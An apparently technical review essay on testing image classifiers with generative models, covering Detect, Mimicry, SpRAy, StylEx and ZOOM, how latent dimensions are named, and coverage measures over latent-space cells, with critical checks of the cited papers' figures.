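- SmoothGrad: the program repeats the gradient calculation on ten slightly altered versions of the input and averages the results, which reduces noise.
- Finite differences: the program changes each channel slightly, generates a new image and records how much the output moves. This doesn't require access to the classifier's weights, but it takes 9,088 runs of the classifier for a single face.

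| Screening method | Average drop in logit | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.506 ± 1.230 | 5.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.581 ± 1.287 | 5.8 |
| Finite differences | 0.062 ± 0.385 | 139.5 |

The drops occurred when Detect perturbed the selected channels, using 50 starting faces. For every method, the spread is larger than the average drop, so some selected channels had a strong effect and many had little. The difference between the gradient and SmoothGrad is small compared with this spread, though Detect's developers chose SmoothGrad. The poor result for finite differences is surprising, since they estimate the same slope as the gradient. The steps may have been so small that rounding errors dominated, or so large that they missed the local slope.

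Most of the strong effects came from channels in early layers, so for later experiments the team kept the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer and five in each of the finest layers.

Detect then moves each of these channels by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, which the researchers set to 10 so that the changes would be visible without creating artefacts. For a classifier with a single logit, the step is

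$$\delta = -\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\alpha_c)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(y).$$

Suppose raising a channel raises the logit. Detect lowers the channel by 10 for a face with glasses and a logit of 5, and raises it by 10 for a face without glasses and a logit of $-5$. Both steps move the logit towards zero, where the classifier's answer changes. With more than two classes, the formula omits $\mathrm{sign}(y)$ because the aim is always to lower the target class's score.

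The program generates an image from the changed code and runs the classifier on it. In the search for spurious features, a channel is influential if changing it lowers the logit by more than 40% of its original size, so $\tau = 0.4\,|y|$. For example, a logit of 5 has to fall below 3, which lowers the probability from 99.3% to below 95.3%. After a drop just past this threshold, the classifier still gives the same answer with high confidence, so an influential channel is not necessarily evidence of a failure.

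In a second run, Detect adjusts only the channels it has labelled relevant and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. When it does, Detect varies the step size to find the smallest step that crosses the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another.

### Deciding whether the classifier was right to respond

To label each influential channel as relevant or spurious, Detect uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model receives the original face, the edited face and a mask that marks where they differ, along with a prompt to check whether glasses have appeared or disappeared and to ignore other changes, such as lighting. Detect collects the model's answers for several faces edited with the same channel. It labels the channel relevant if most answers are "yes" and spurious otherwise.

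Chen and colleagues compared the answers of seven vision-language models with those of people. They recruited 69 participants, who answered 1,069 questions, and discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks. Some questions were about whether an edit had changed the relevant feature, and others were about the correct label for an image near the decision boundary. The models agreed with people less about edits than about labels, where all but one model came close to the level of agreement among people. The team selected a small model, Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking, for its combination of agreement, cost and speed.

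The comparison supports using the model to detect whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. It doesn't test whether the edit changed only one feature, as the definitions require. If a channel removes the glasses and also raises the eyebrows, the correct answer to the prompt is "yes", so Detect labels the channel relevant and any effect of the eyebrows goes unnoticed. If a channel alters the eyebrows, the lighting and the skin texture together, the correct answer is "no", and the label "spurious" doesn't show which of the three affected the classifier. An artefact too faint for the vision-language model or the annotators to see would also be labelled "spurious".

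The definitions also treat a drop in confidence as a fault whenever the correct answer stays the same, which is too strict for some features. For example, the style of the glasses' frame was one of the most frequent spurious features found for the convolutional classifier. But a thinner or paler frame is harder to see, so a well-calibrated classifier should be less certain that the face has glasses. The same is true of glasses in poor light. To separate justified drops in confidence from spurious ones, a tester could ask people how sure they are that the edited face has glasses, or count only edits that make the classifier's answer wrong.

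For some systems, Detect skips the vision-language model. For example, it tests YOLOv8, an object detector, on images from a generator trained only on cars. Since every image should show a car, it treats every feature that influences the output as irrelevant to the correct label. But YOLOv8 identified only 78.83% of the photographs in a car collection as cars, or 97.63% when "truck" also counted, because some vehicles were ambiguous. An edit that makes a car look more like a pickup could therefore justifiably lower the "car" score.

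### Detect compared with Mimicry

Detect's developers compared its speed and precision with those of Mimicry, an earlier test generator by Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*. Mimicry looks for images on which a classifier is undecided between two classes. It generates an image of one class, finds the class that the classifier considers second most likely, and generates an image of that class as a target. It then mixes the $W$ codes of the two images layer by layer:

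$$w' = \kappa\, w_0 + (1-\kappa)\, w_g,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting code, $w_g$ is the target code, and $\kappa$ contains a separate weight for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the classifier gives both classes about the same probability. In the original evaluation, the search could use up to 15,000 predictions for each image. Mimicry needs only the classifier's outputs and not its weights, but it can change many features at once.

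Weissl and colleagues measure success by the distance between the classifier's output and a perfect tie between two classes. If the output probabilities are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the distance from the tie (0.5, 0.5, 0) is $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.08^2+0.10^2}\approx0.13$. Chen's team used this kind of distance in its comparison, with 50 starting images. The results for cars and dogs come from a simplified version of Detect that does not separate relevant from spurious channels.

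| Task | Detect, seconds | Mimicry, seconds | Detect, boundary distance | Mimicry, boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 1.3 | 96.8 | 0.035 | 2.996 |
| Gender | 1.3 | 96.3 | 2.442 | 1.867 |
| Cars | 3.2 | 51.0 | 0.644 | 0.259 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 | 12.3 | 0.457 | 0.422 |

The distances can be compared only within a row. A probability can't be 2.996 away from a tie, so the values for eyeglasses and gender must be in different units, probably logits.

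Detect got much closer to the boundary than Mimicry for eyeglasses, showed no clear difference for dog breeds, and was clearly worse for cars. For gender, Detect's full version was also farther from the boundary than Mimicry, while its simplified version reached 0.566. Chen and colleagues suggest that broad features such as gender require changes across the whole face, and that the car detector responds only to coarse changes. A search over single channels also misses any failure that occurs only when two features change together. Le Coz's team expected to find new corner cases by moving several channels at once.

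Detect changed the images less than Mimicry in all four tasks. For eyeglasses, the structural similarity between the original and edited images was 0.73 with Detect and 0.42 with Mimicry, where 1 means identical. Having fewer visible differences helps attribution because it leaves fewer possible explanations, but more than one feature may still have changed.

The difference in runtime is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Detect's 1.3 seconds for eyeglasses is less than the 5.8 seconds SmoothGrad took to screen the channels, so it presumably excludes screening. With screening included, Detect would take about 7 seconds, making it roughly 14 times as fast as Mimicry instead of 75 times. Detect also had access to the classifier's weights in this comparison. Without them, a tester would have to use finite differences, and screening alone would take longer than Mimicry's entire search.

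### Two accurate classifiers that respond to different features

Chen's team ran Detect on the two eyeglasses classifiers introduced at the beginning, both of which have test accuracies above 99%. One is a ResNet50, a convolutional network, and the team trained all its layers on celebrity faces. The other, SWAG ViT, is a vision transformer, and they trained only a small final part of it, leaving the pretrained layers fixed. They ran Detect on both with 88 starting faces and kept only the channels that influenced the output for more than one face.

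| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Influential edits, total | 548 | 524 |
| Influential edits, kept | 415 | 168 |
| Influential channels, total | 236 | 450 |
| Influential channels, kept | 94 | 60 |
| Kept edits, relevant / spurious | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
| Channels, relevant / spurious | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The relevance ratio is the share of influential channels that are relevant. By this measure, ResNet50 responds more to the glasses than SWAG ViT does, and less to spurious features, which should not matter. The most frequent spurious features for ResNet50 included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing, while those for SWAG ViT included face width, lighting and exposure.

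The channel counts are inconsistent. The labeled channels total $68+36=104$ for ResNet50 and $39+56=95$ for SWAG ViT, but the researchers kept only 94 and 60. Unless the table contains an error, at least 10 channels for ResNet50 and at least 35 for SWAG ViT were labeled both relevant and spurious. A majority vote for each channel should have prevented this.

One possible reason is that the same channel changes different features on different faces. It might remove the glasses from one face but only make the frame thinner on another. "Relevant" and "spurious" would then describe individual edits, because the channel wouldn't stand for the single feature that the definitions assume. This would be true of more than half of SWAG ViT's 60 channels.

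The ratios also depend on how channels with both labels are counted. The published values equal $68/104\approx0.65$ and $39/95\approx0.41$, so they count each of these channels twice in the denominator. Dividing by the number of distinct channels gives $68/94\approx0.72$ and $39/60=0.65$, which narrows the gap from about 0.24 to 0.07. Counting a channel as relevant only if it has no other label gives $58/94\approx0.62$ and $4/60\approx0.07$, which widens the gap to about 0.55. These calculations assume that every kept channel has at least one label.

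Based on other numbers in the table, the counts of 94 and 60 could be wrong. The researchers removed channels that influenced only one face, so each removed channel should account for exactly one removed edit. For ResNet50, they removed $548-415=133$ edits, which would leave $236-133=103$ channels, one fewer than the label sum of 104 but nine more than the stated 94. For SWAG ViT, they removed $524-168=356$ edits, which would leave $450-356=94$ channels, one fewer than the label sum of 95 but 34 more than the stated 60. If the stated counts are misprints, the double labels disappear and the published ratios are correct. But the totals of 236 and 450 might count channels with two labels twice, in which case the double labels are real.

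No corrected table seems to be available. The preprint's record shows only the version Chen and colleagues submitted on 20 January 2026. Fortiss, the researchers' institute in Munich, lists the paper as under submission and links to that first version.

The labels for the individual edits add up correctly, so counting edits avoids the problem. Of the kept edits, $329/415\approx79\%$ were relevant for ResNet50 and $55/168\approx33\%$ for SWAG ViT. ResNet50 has the higher share of relevant responses under every count, though the difference varies from 0.07 to 0.55. The comparison also leaves out more of SWAG ViT's influential edits (about two thirds) than of ResNet50's (about a quarter), because so many of SWAG ViT's channels affected only a single face.

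The relevance ratio counts channels, so it depends on how the generator divides features among them. A ratio of 0.65 therefore does not mean that a classifier relies on glasses for 65% of its decision. If a different generator used ten channels for lighting instead of two, the ratio for a lighting-sensitive classifier could fall without any change to the classifier. Both classifiers were tested with the same generator, so comparing their ratios is fairer than interpreting either one on its own.

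Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG ViT's fixed layers may have limited its adaptation to the task, but the two classifiers also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. Testing the effect of the fixed layers would require two versions of the same transformer, one with fixed layers and one without. The results also conflict with the team's assumption that sensitivity depends mainly on the generator's structure, since 236 channels influenced one classifier and 450 the other with the same generator and task. The team had tested its screening methods only on faces and used this assumption to argue that the findings transfer to other tasks.

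The paper also reports that relevant channels were concentrated in coarse layers and spurious ones were more often in middle and late layers. The screening affects this pattern because it admits up to 15 channels from each early or middle layer but only five from each of the finest layers. A tester therefore can't use the pattern to estimate how many spurious channels the finest layers contain.

### Detect compared with clustered heatmaps

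Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is an alternative that works without a generator. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced it to find classifiers that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) SpRAy computes a heatmap for each image, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, and groups similar ones with spectral clustering, which finds groups in a network of pairwise similarities. If one group of heatmaps highlights the background, for example, the classifier may be relying on the background to classify those images.

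People still have to interpret the groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports that people also read the cluster structure by hand in the original version of the method, which the paper extended with two-dimensional plots of the clustering results.

Chen's team found no official code for SpRAy, so it wrote its own version and applied it to the eyeglasses task. The calculation suggested nine groups, but the plot showed a mostly continuous cloud. The heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses, so the classifier may have relied on the glasses or on another feature in the same place. The team concluded that SpRAy could not reliably identify spurious features.

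That conclusion is too broad to draw from one task. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), SpRAy worked well on MNIST zeros, half of which the researchers had coloured red. The heatmaps formed two groups, one for digits that the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. This case was easier because the researchers had planted a single strong cue and knew what to look for. Frame style and eyebrow height affect nearly the same pixels as the glasses, so heatmaps are unlikely to separate them.

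The eyeglasses comparison can't verify either method because the classifier's real faults aren't known. SpRAy's failure to produce clear groups doesn't confirm that the channels Detect labelled spurious are real faults. Planting a fault, as Dunn and colleagues did, would be a better test. For example, a researcher could train an eyeglasses classifier on photographs in which everyone with glasses also wears a hat, then check whether Detect finds the hat channels. Repeating the search on a classifier trained on balanced photographs would show how many hat channels Detect reports without the planted fault.

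### Retraining on the edited faces

Chen and colleagues also used the edited faces to retrain ResNet50. They kept a face's original label if the edit had changed a spurious feature, and used a new label from the vision-language model if it had changed a relevant one. They mixed 20% edited faces with 80% original training photographs and updated only the network's final layer, using a low learning rate and at most 20 passes through the data. Accuracy stayed at 99.7% on ordinary test photographs and rose from 93.5% to 100% on held-out edited faces near the decision boundary.

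The starting accuracy of 93.5% was measured on images for which Detect had changed the classifier's answer by editing a relevant channel. The vision-language model labelled these images again after the edit, and the original classifier's answers matched the new labels for all but 6.5% of them. In most cases, then, the edit had added or removed the glasses, and the classifier had responded correctly. A tester who counted every changed answer as a failure would have counted about fifteen times as many failures as there were.

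The rise to 100% is weaker evidence of a repair. The researchers held out a random 20% of the relabelled images, so edits of the same face could appear in both the training and test data. The same generator produced both sets, and the same vision-language model labelled them. The classifier might have learned how that generator renders faint glasses without getting better at recognising them in photographs, where its accuracy did not change. The results cover only accuracy, so they do not show whether eyebrow height or clothing still shifts the retrained classifier's output.

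## Naming the feature that a latent dimension controls

Detect can show that a style channel shifts the output of an eyeglasses classifier while the glasses stay on, but the channel number doesn't tell an engineer which training photographs to collect. A person or program has to name what the channel changes in the image, and that name can be wrong even when the effect is real. Suppose a traversal raises the eyebrows and also deepens the shadow beneath them, but the classifier reacts only to the shadow. If the tester reports "eyebrow height", the engineer will look for photographs of people with raised eyebrows, which may not fix the fault.

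People can name the feature that a latent dimension controls by watching traversals, or software can name it by measuring the images. A tester can also choose the name first and then use the generator to produce a matching change.

### Training the generator with the classifier

People can name only what the generator draws, and an ordinary generator may leave out the feature that the classifier relies on. When the developers of StylEx trained a generator on retinal photographs without using the classifier, it produced only healthy retinas. *Explaining in Style* therefore brings the classifier into the training. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code $w$, and the program appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to this code. Affine maps turn the combined list into style values, from which the generator draws a copy $x'$. Training minimises the sum

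$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathrm{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards realistic images, and the second is a regulariser that StyleGAN2 already uses. The third compares the copy with the original by their pixels, by a perceptual distance, and by the codes the encoder assigns to them. The last term penalises a copy that the classifier scores differently from the original. If the copy loses a faint lesion and the classifier's probability of disease falls from 0.9 to 0.2, this term is about 1.36, even if only a few pixels differ.

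A search called AttFind then looks for channels that push images towards a class, such as "young":

1. It takes images that the classifier assigns to another class, moves every style channel up and down in each, and records the change in the logit for "young".
2. It averages these changes over the images and selects the channel and direction with the largest increase.
3. It removes the images in which this channel alone raised the logit by more than a threshold.
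4. It repeats the selection on the remaining images until it has enough channels or no images are left.

Removing images in the third step helps the search find channels that matter only for a minority of faces. However, AttFind discards any channel that raises the average score in both directions. If a digit classifier mistakes a 7 for a 1 both when the stroke is very thin and when it is very thick, the search could discard the thickness channel. A tester can avoid this by ranking upward and downward moves separately. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 9,088 channels require 18,176 edited images for each starting image.

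The developers tested whether altering up to ten of the selected channels together could change the classifier's answer on 1,000 random images. They also tested whether people could recognise the changes. Participants saw two animations of one channel and chose which of two further animations showed the same channel, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares StylEx to AttFind applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2 and to the channel selection method that Wu and colleagues proposed for StyleSpace.

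| Classifier | Flipped, StylEx | Flipped, ordinary generator | Flipped, Wu's selection | Recognised, StylEx | Recognised, Wu's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% | 96% | 78% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% | 98% | 85% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% | 92% | 91% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% | 93% | 65% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% | – | – |
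| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |

Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, so someone testing the eyeglasses classifier might be able to use an existing generator. It made a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. The flip rates don't support attributing a failure to any single channel, because the search could change up to ten channels at once. For cats and dogs, flipping the classification of 94% of the images took 40 channels.

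People can recognise a change without having a word for it, so a second group of participants named the changes. They watched four animations of one channel and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The test covered only faces and the cat-and-dog classifier, because most people have everyday words for what changes in them. For all but one of the StylEx channels, every description shared a word; with Wu's selection, this was true of fewer than half of the channels. Everyone wrote "glasses" for the top StylEx channel of the age classifier. Only two StylEx channels had the same most common word.

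The agreement is good, but neither test would detect leakage. If a channel added glasses and faint wrinkles to every face, participants could easily recognise it, and they would all write "glasses" because the instructions were to name only the most prominent change. The wrinkles might still account for most of the effect on an age classifier.

### Physicians as namers

Medical images need specialists to name their features. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. They ranked channels by how often changing them moved the predicted probability by more than 0.15. A clinical specialist then described what changed in the images, and a panel that included social scientists and machine learning engineers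 discussed why the classifier might use that feature.

Some names matched textbook signs, which served as a check on the method. For example, spokes in the lens raised the prediction of a cataract. Other names were unexpected. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the prediction of low haemoglobin and went with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a clue to sex and age.

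A feature's name and the explanation for its effect need separate tests. Someone could test the name "eyeliner" by photographing the same eyes with and without it, but testing the panel's explanation would require data on who wears eyeliner and who has low haemoglobin. A feature with a clear name can also have a doubtful explanation. A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the prediction of poorly controlled blood sugar, although the ring and high blood sugar both become more common with age. The panel guessed that the sickest older patients had already left the screening programme that supplied the photographs.

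The paper names one feature inconsistently. In the results section, darker chest X-rays raised the prediction of an abnormality, and the paper calls this over-exposure. That is the right term, because more radiation darkens an X-ray image. But the abstract calls the same finding underexposure, and the discussion calls it low exposure. An engineer who read only the abstract might collect pale X-rays when the classifier's problem is with dark ones. Reporting the measured brightness next to the name would prevent this mistake.

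Lang and colleagues couldn't measure whether experts working independently would name the features the same way, because one ophthalmologist reviewed all the eye photographs, one radiologist reviewed the X-rays, and the panel settled its interpretations in discussion. They acknowledge that the experts could see some changes they couldn't describe. They don't report how many in the main article, so readers can't tell whether the named channels account for most of the classifiers' behaviour or only the part that is easiest to describe.

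DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a stricter procedure in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (published in a journal in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*). They examined five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from phone apps, on melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them. For each classifier and each of 192 lesions, a generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant, making 960 pairs.

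Two dermatologists independently described the differences between the pictures in each pair. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which picture it had classified as malignant, and the program shuffled the order. Each described the first 100 pairs in free text. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into a list of preset names. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose names from the list or add new ones.

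For every classifier, the difference named most often was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Less expectedly, the dermatologists named pinker background skin in 42% of one classifier's pairs of dermoscopic images (close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument). To test the effect of pinkness without the generator, the team shifted the colours of 20,260 real images. Making the images pinker made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, as expected from the named differences.

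The test also supported a better name than "pinker background skin", which sounds like a property of the patient. The tint often covered the whole picture, so the researchers attribute it to lighting or the camera's colour balance. They couldn't test most of the other names this way because no existing tool could reliably add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without altering anything else.

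DeGrave and colleagues' generator can also change several features at once, so the names describe differences between two pictures rather than the effect of one latent dimension. For this reason, "darker background skin" could mean skin tone, lighting or a camera setting. They say they cannot tell which from their images, although an engineer would need different photographs for each.

The dermatologists marked 4% of the images as impossible to assess because of artefacts. That isn't the share of changes left unnamed, since a dermatologist can name the pigmentation in a pair and miss a second difference. The study's agreement scores don't compare the two namers either. They compare each dermatologist with the classifier on which picture looks more malignant. The scores are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

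$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A tester should apply the same correction to names. Suppose two namers each report darker pigmentation in 60% of pairs. Even if they answered at random, they would agree on whether to report it in $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of pairs. An observed agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of only 0.375. A shared list of preset names can raise agreement further without making two people see the same thing.

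### Parsers, landmark detectors and language models

Software can remove the disagreement between namers, though not the errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, use face analysis programs to restrict what a latent direction may change, so the restriction itself supplies the name. A face parser, which divides a face into regions, marks the mouth with a mask $m$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the masked image with respect to the code. A short step $\alpha$ along a unit vector $n$ changes the mouth by approximately

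$$\big\|m\odot G(u+\alpha n) - m\odot G(u)\big\|^2 \approx \alpha^2\, n^\top J^\top J\, n.$$

Moving the latent code along an eigenvector of $J^\top J$ changes the mouth if the eigenvalue is large and leaves it unchanged if the eigenvalue is near zero. A second calculation, for the rest of the image, finds the directions that leave everything outside the mouth unchanged. The method keeps the directions that change the mouth and nothing else.

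A landmark detector, which locates points such as the corners of the eyes, lets researchers restrict shape in the same way. The first direction for changing the outline of the face also opened the mouth. Holding the other landmarks still prevented this, but the skin colour still changed until it was restricted too. Each added restriction also made the outline move less for the same step size. Li and colleagues examine a classifier by projecting the gradient of its score onto the remaining directions, which gives the change in outline that raises the score fastest.

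These names are only as specific as the restriction. "Mouth appearance" covers lipstick, parted lips and a missing tooth, so someone still has to look at the image to identify the feature. The restriction also holds only for short steps in the latent space.

Measurements can replace human inspection when there are too many dimensions for people to check by eye. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) argue in *Linking in Style* that human inspection is subjective and feasible for only a few features. They study single units in a classifier's penultimate layer, using a linear map from that layer to the latent space of StyleGAN-XL, a generator that covers all the ImageNet classes. A segmentation network, trained on five hand-labelled images for each of a subset of classes, divides each image into nine kinds of parts, such as eyes. They then measure the area, brightness, texture, elongation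 and angle of each part, giving 45 measurements per image. The same measurements would work on the images in a traversal.

To check whether a change is confined to one feature, Wehrheim and colleagues calculate a sparsity score,

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{k}-1},$$

where $x$ lists the changes in the $k$ measures. The score is 1 if only one measure changes and 0 if all change equally. If two of the 45 change equally, it is still 0.93, so a tester should read the list of changes as well as the score. The measurements are repeatable, but a segmentation network that mistakes a dark patch of fur for an eye may repeat that mistake in every image. Parts that nobody labelled have no measures of their own. Someone also has to turn "smaller eye area, lower brightness" into a name such as "half-closed eyes".

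Vision-language models have a much larger vocabulary. Detect's yes-or-no question about the glasses doesn't identify spurious features, and the models agreed with people less on such questions than on labels. A tester could instead ask the model to describe what changed between two pictures, but it might name a plausible change even when the pictures are identical. Including some identical pairs would show how often this happens.

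### Choosing the name before the image

The 2023 paper *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* introduced ZOOM, which starts from words the tester types. It uses CLIP, a network trained to assign similar codes to an image and its caption. To find a direction for bangs, ZOOM subtracts the CLIP code for "a face" from the code for "a face with bangs". It then converts this difference into a direction in StyleSpace, using a record of how each style channel changes the CLIP code of the generated image, and drops channels with little relevance.

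An optimiser moves the code forwards or backwards along this direction to find the image that shifts the classifier's output most. Penalties discourage changes to the picture's overall structure and to the feature that the classifier is supposed to detect, such as the glasses for the eyeglasses classifier. The average shift in probability is the classifier's sensitivity to the word. ZOOM repeats this for every word on the list, then normalises the sensitivities and draws them as a bar chart.

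The researchers tested the method on classifiers with planted faults. They trained one age classifier on photographs in which nearly all the young people had bangs and almost no one else did. Bangs had the highest bar, and a similar test with lipstick also succeeded. These tests were easy in one respect, since the planted feature was already on the list. Because of normalisation, some bar will look tallest even if the classifier barely reacts to any of the words, so a tester should also report the unnormalised changes.

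The researchers repeated the bangs test with AttGAN, a generator trained on labels for 15 facial features. AttGAN also identified bangs, but the classifier seemed less sensitive to the other features than it did under ZOOM. According to the paper, this is probably because AttGAN separates features better. If so, some of ZOOM's smaller bars come from leakage. Bushy eyebrows had a strong effect on an ordinary eyeglasses classifier. Similarly, Detect often identified eyebrow height for its ResNet50. Because eyebrows sit next to glasses frames, leakage between the two could explain both results.

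CLIP supplies the directions and then measures whether each edit changed mainly the intended feature. By this measure, most did, but CLIP's mistakes can affect both the edit and the check, as with InterFaceGAN's scoring network. The paper lists its assumption that CLIP is unbiased as a limitation.

A user study provides a partly independent check. For faces, participants in two groups agreed in 94% and 91% of their answers that the edit had left the correct label unchanged. For animals, the figures were 90% and 88%. The remaining answers, up to 12%, suggest that the classifier may have been right to change its output. Participants also picked out the edited faces 62% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some edits left visible traces. Participants weren't asked to name the change, so the study didn't test whether the typed names were accurate.

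This approach names every direction but tests only the features that someone has listed. In ZOOM's results, the search with the initial words flipped the age classifier's answer on 62% of images. Adding "beard" raised this to 72%, "smiling" to 87% and "lipstick" to 91%. A tester who had stopped at the first list would have missed many failures and had no warning that the list was incomplete.

Text-to-image models remove the need for a generator trained on one kind of subject. The tester writes prompts such as "a woman with short hair and round glasses in dim light", generates several images for each, and records how often the system under test fails. The number of prompts is a difficulty, because six features with four values each allow 4,096 combinations, which would require 204,800 images at 50 per combination. Le Coz's team has since used Bayesian optimisation for this kind of search.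 In general, this method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict a failure rate, with an uncertainty, for every untested combination. It then tests a combination where failures seem likely or the prediction is very uncertain, and updates the model.

However, the generator may ignore "round" or draw dim light as a night scene with a different background, so the tester has to check the images before using the prompt's wording in a failure report.

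### Testing names for expectation

Someone naming a dimension who knows that the system detects glasses may look for changes around the eyes and find them. The dermatologists in DeGrave's study didn't know which picture the classifier considered malignant, but for each pair they first had to say which one looked more like a melanoma. That question could have directed their attention to the signs that dermatologists already use. The researchers acknowledge that human biases may have led the dermatologists to miss patterns that only a classifier uses.

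A blind test can measure this effect. The tester hides the system's task and output from the namers and mixes traversals of influential channels with control traversals. Some controls move channels that don't affect the system, and others show the same image throughout. If the namers write "eyebrows" for 12 of 40 influential traversals and for 11 of 40 controls that leave the eyebrows unchanged, the name probably comes from expectation. If they write it for only one of those controls, they are probably seeing a real change.

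A second group can then test whether the name is enough to identify the channel. Each person reads a name and picks the matching traversal from five, all made from starting images that the namers never saw. In 40 independent trials, guessing would give eight correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Sixteen correct answers would be strong evidence that the name describes something visible in the traversal.

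The four wrong options determine how precise a name has to be to pass. If they change hair colour, head pose, lighting and smile, "older" would be enough to identify a channel that adds both glasses and wrinkles. The tester should therefore include one traversal that adds only glasses and another that adds only wrinkles. If people choose these as often as the original channel, the name is too vague for a failure report.

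## Failure rates and coverage over combinations of features

Even a well-tested name describes only the failures that a tester happened to find. An engineer also needs to know how often the system under test fails across a range of inputs, such as thick, left-leaning digits, and which combinations of features nobody has tested. To find out either, a tester first divides the inputs into cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test, and a cell's failure rate is the share of its inputs that the system gets wrong. A tester can learn little about failure rates from full coverage, because a system that fails on half of the images in a cell still has an even chance of passing a single test there.

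### Cells in the latent space

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed a measure called manifold combination coverage. It divides each latent dimension of a VAE into $k$ sections of equal probability. A cell is a combination of one section from each dimension, so $d$ dimensions give $k^d$ cells. They used eight dimensions and three sections per dimension, numbers they call arbitrary, which gives $3^8=6{,}561$ cells. With three sections, the boundaries for a standard normal dimension are at about $-0.43$ and $0.43$.

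They compared this measure with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a test set activates. The test images came from EMNIST, which has 28,000 images of each digit. Images of a single digit filled between 14% and 30% of the cells, and all ten digits together filled 83.6%. Neuron coverage was 73.3% or 73.4% for each digit alone and 73.5% for all ten, so a tester using it would hardly notice if nine of the ten digits were missing.

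The researchers also calculated how closely each measure was associated with the class label, using Cramér's V:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns departs from independence, and $n$ is the number of observations. The value ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It was 0.83 for manifold combination coverage, 0.13 for neuron coverage, and 0.42 for a variant of neuron coverage that counts only unusually high or low activations.

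The class label was the only feature in this comparison. Stroke thickness is a hypothetical example in the paper of what a latent dimension might control. The value of 0.83 means images in the same cell mostly show the same digit. It doesn't show that any single dimension tracks thickness, slant or the label, because a cell fixes all eight dimensions.

The number of cells also grows very quickly. In their study of Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), Dola and colleagues report about $10^{81}$ full combinations for several of the image datasets. They add that noise dimensions distort the measure. The encoder's means in such a dimension are all close to zero, so every image falls into the middle of three sections, and two thirds of the cells stay empty whatever the tests. This evidently didn't happen with the eight-dimensional VAE, since the MNIST training images filled 88.8% of its cells.

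### Covering pairs and triples

IDC avoids the explosion by counting combinations of only $t$ dimensions at a time. It calculates the coverage of a test set in five steps:

1. A detector removes images that don't resemble the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into a code, and the program ignores the noise dimensions.
3. The program removes codes that are unusually close to the centre of the latent space or unusually far from it.
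4. It divides each dimension into intervals of equal probability and records the interval into which each code falls.
5. It counts the $t$-way combinations of intervals that occur in the test set and divides by the number of possible ones.

With $d$ dimensions, each divided into $m$ intervals, there are at most $\binom{d}{t}m^t$ combinations of intervals from $t$ dimensions. Eight dimensions with three intervals each give $28\times 9=252$ pairs, compared with $3^8=6{,}561$ cells in the full grid.

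The third step is the radial constraint. In a standard normal distribution with many dimensions, nearly all codes lie in a shell around the centre, and the squared distance from the centre follows a chi-squared distribution. The tester chooses the share of codes the shell should contain. For five dimensions and a share of 99.99%, the shell extends from a distance of 0.25 to 5.22. IDC's total includes only the combinations of intervals that touch the shell.

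A small example from the study uses four images for dSprites, a collection of simple shapes. The detector rejects one image because it is entirely black. The VAE has five useful dimensions, each with four intervals, so there are 20 intervals to cover individually. The remaining three images cover 11 of them, or 55%, and two more well-chosen images can cover the rest.

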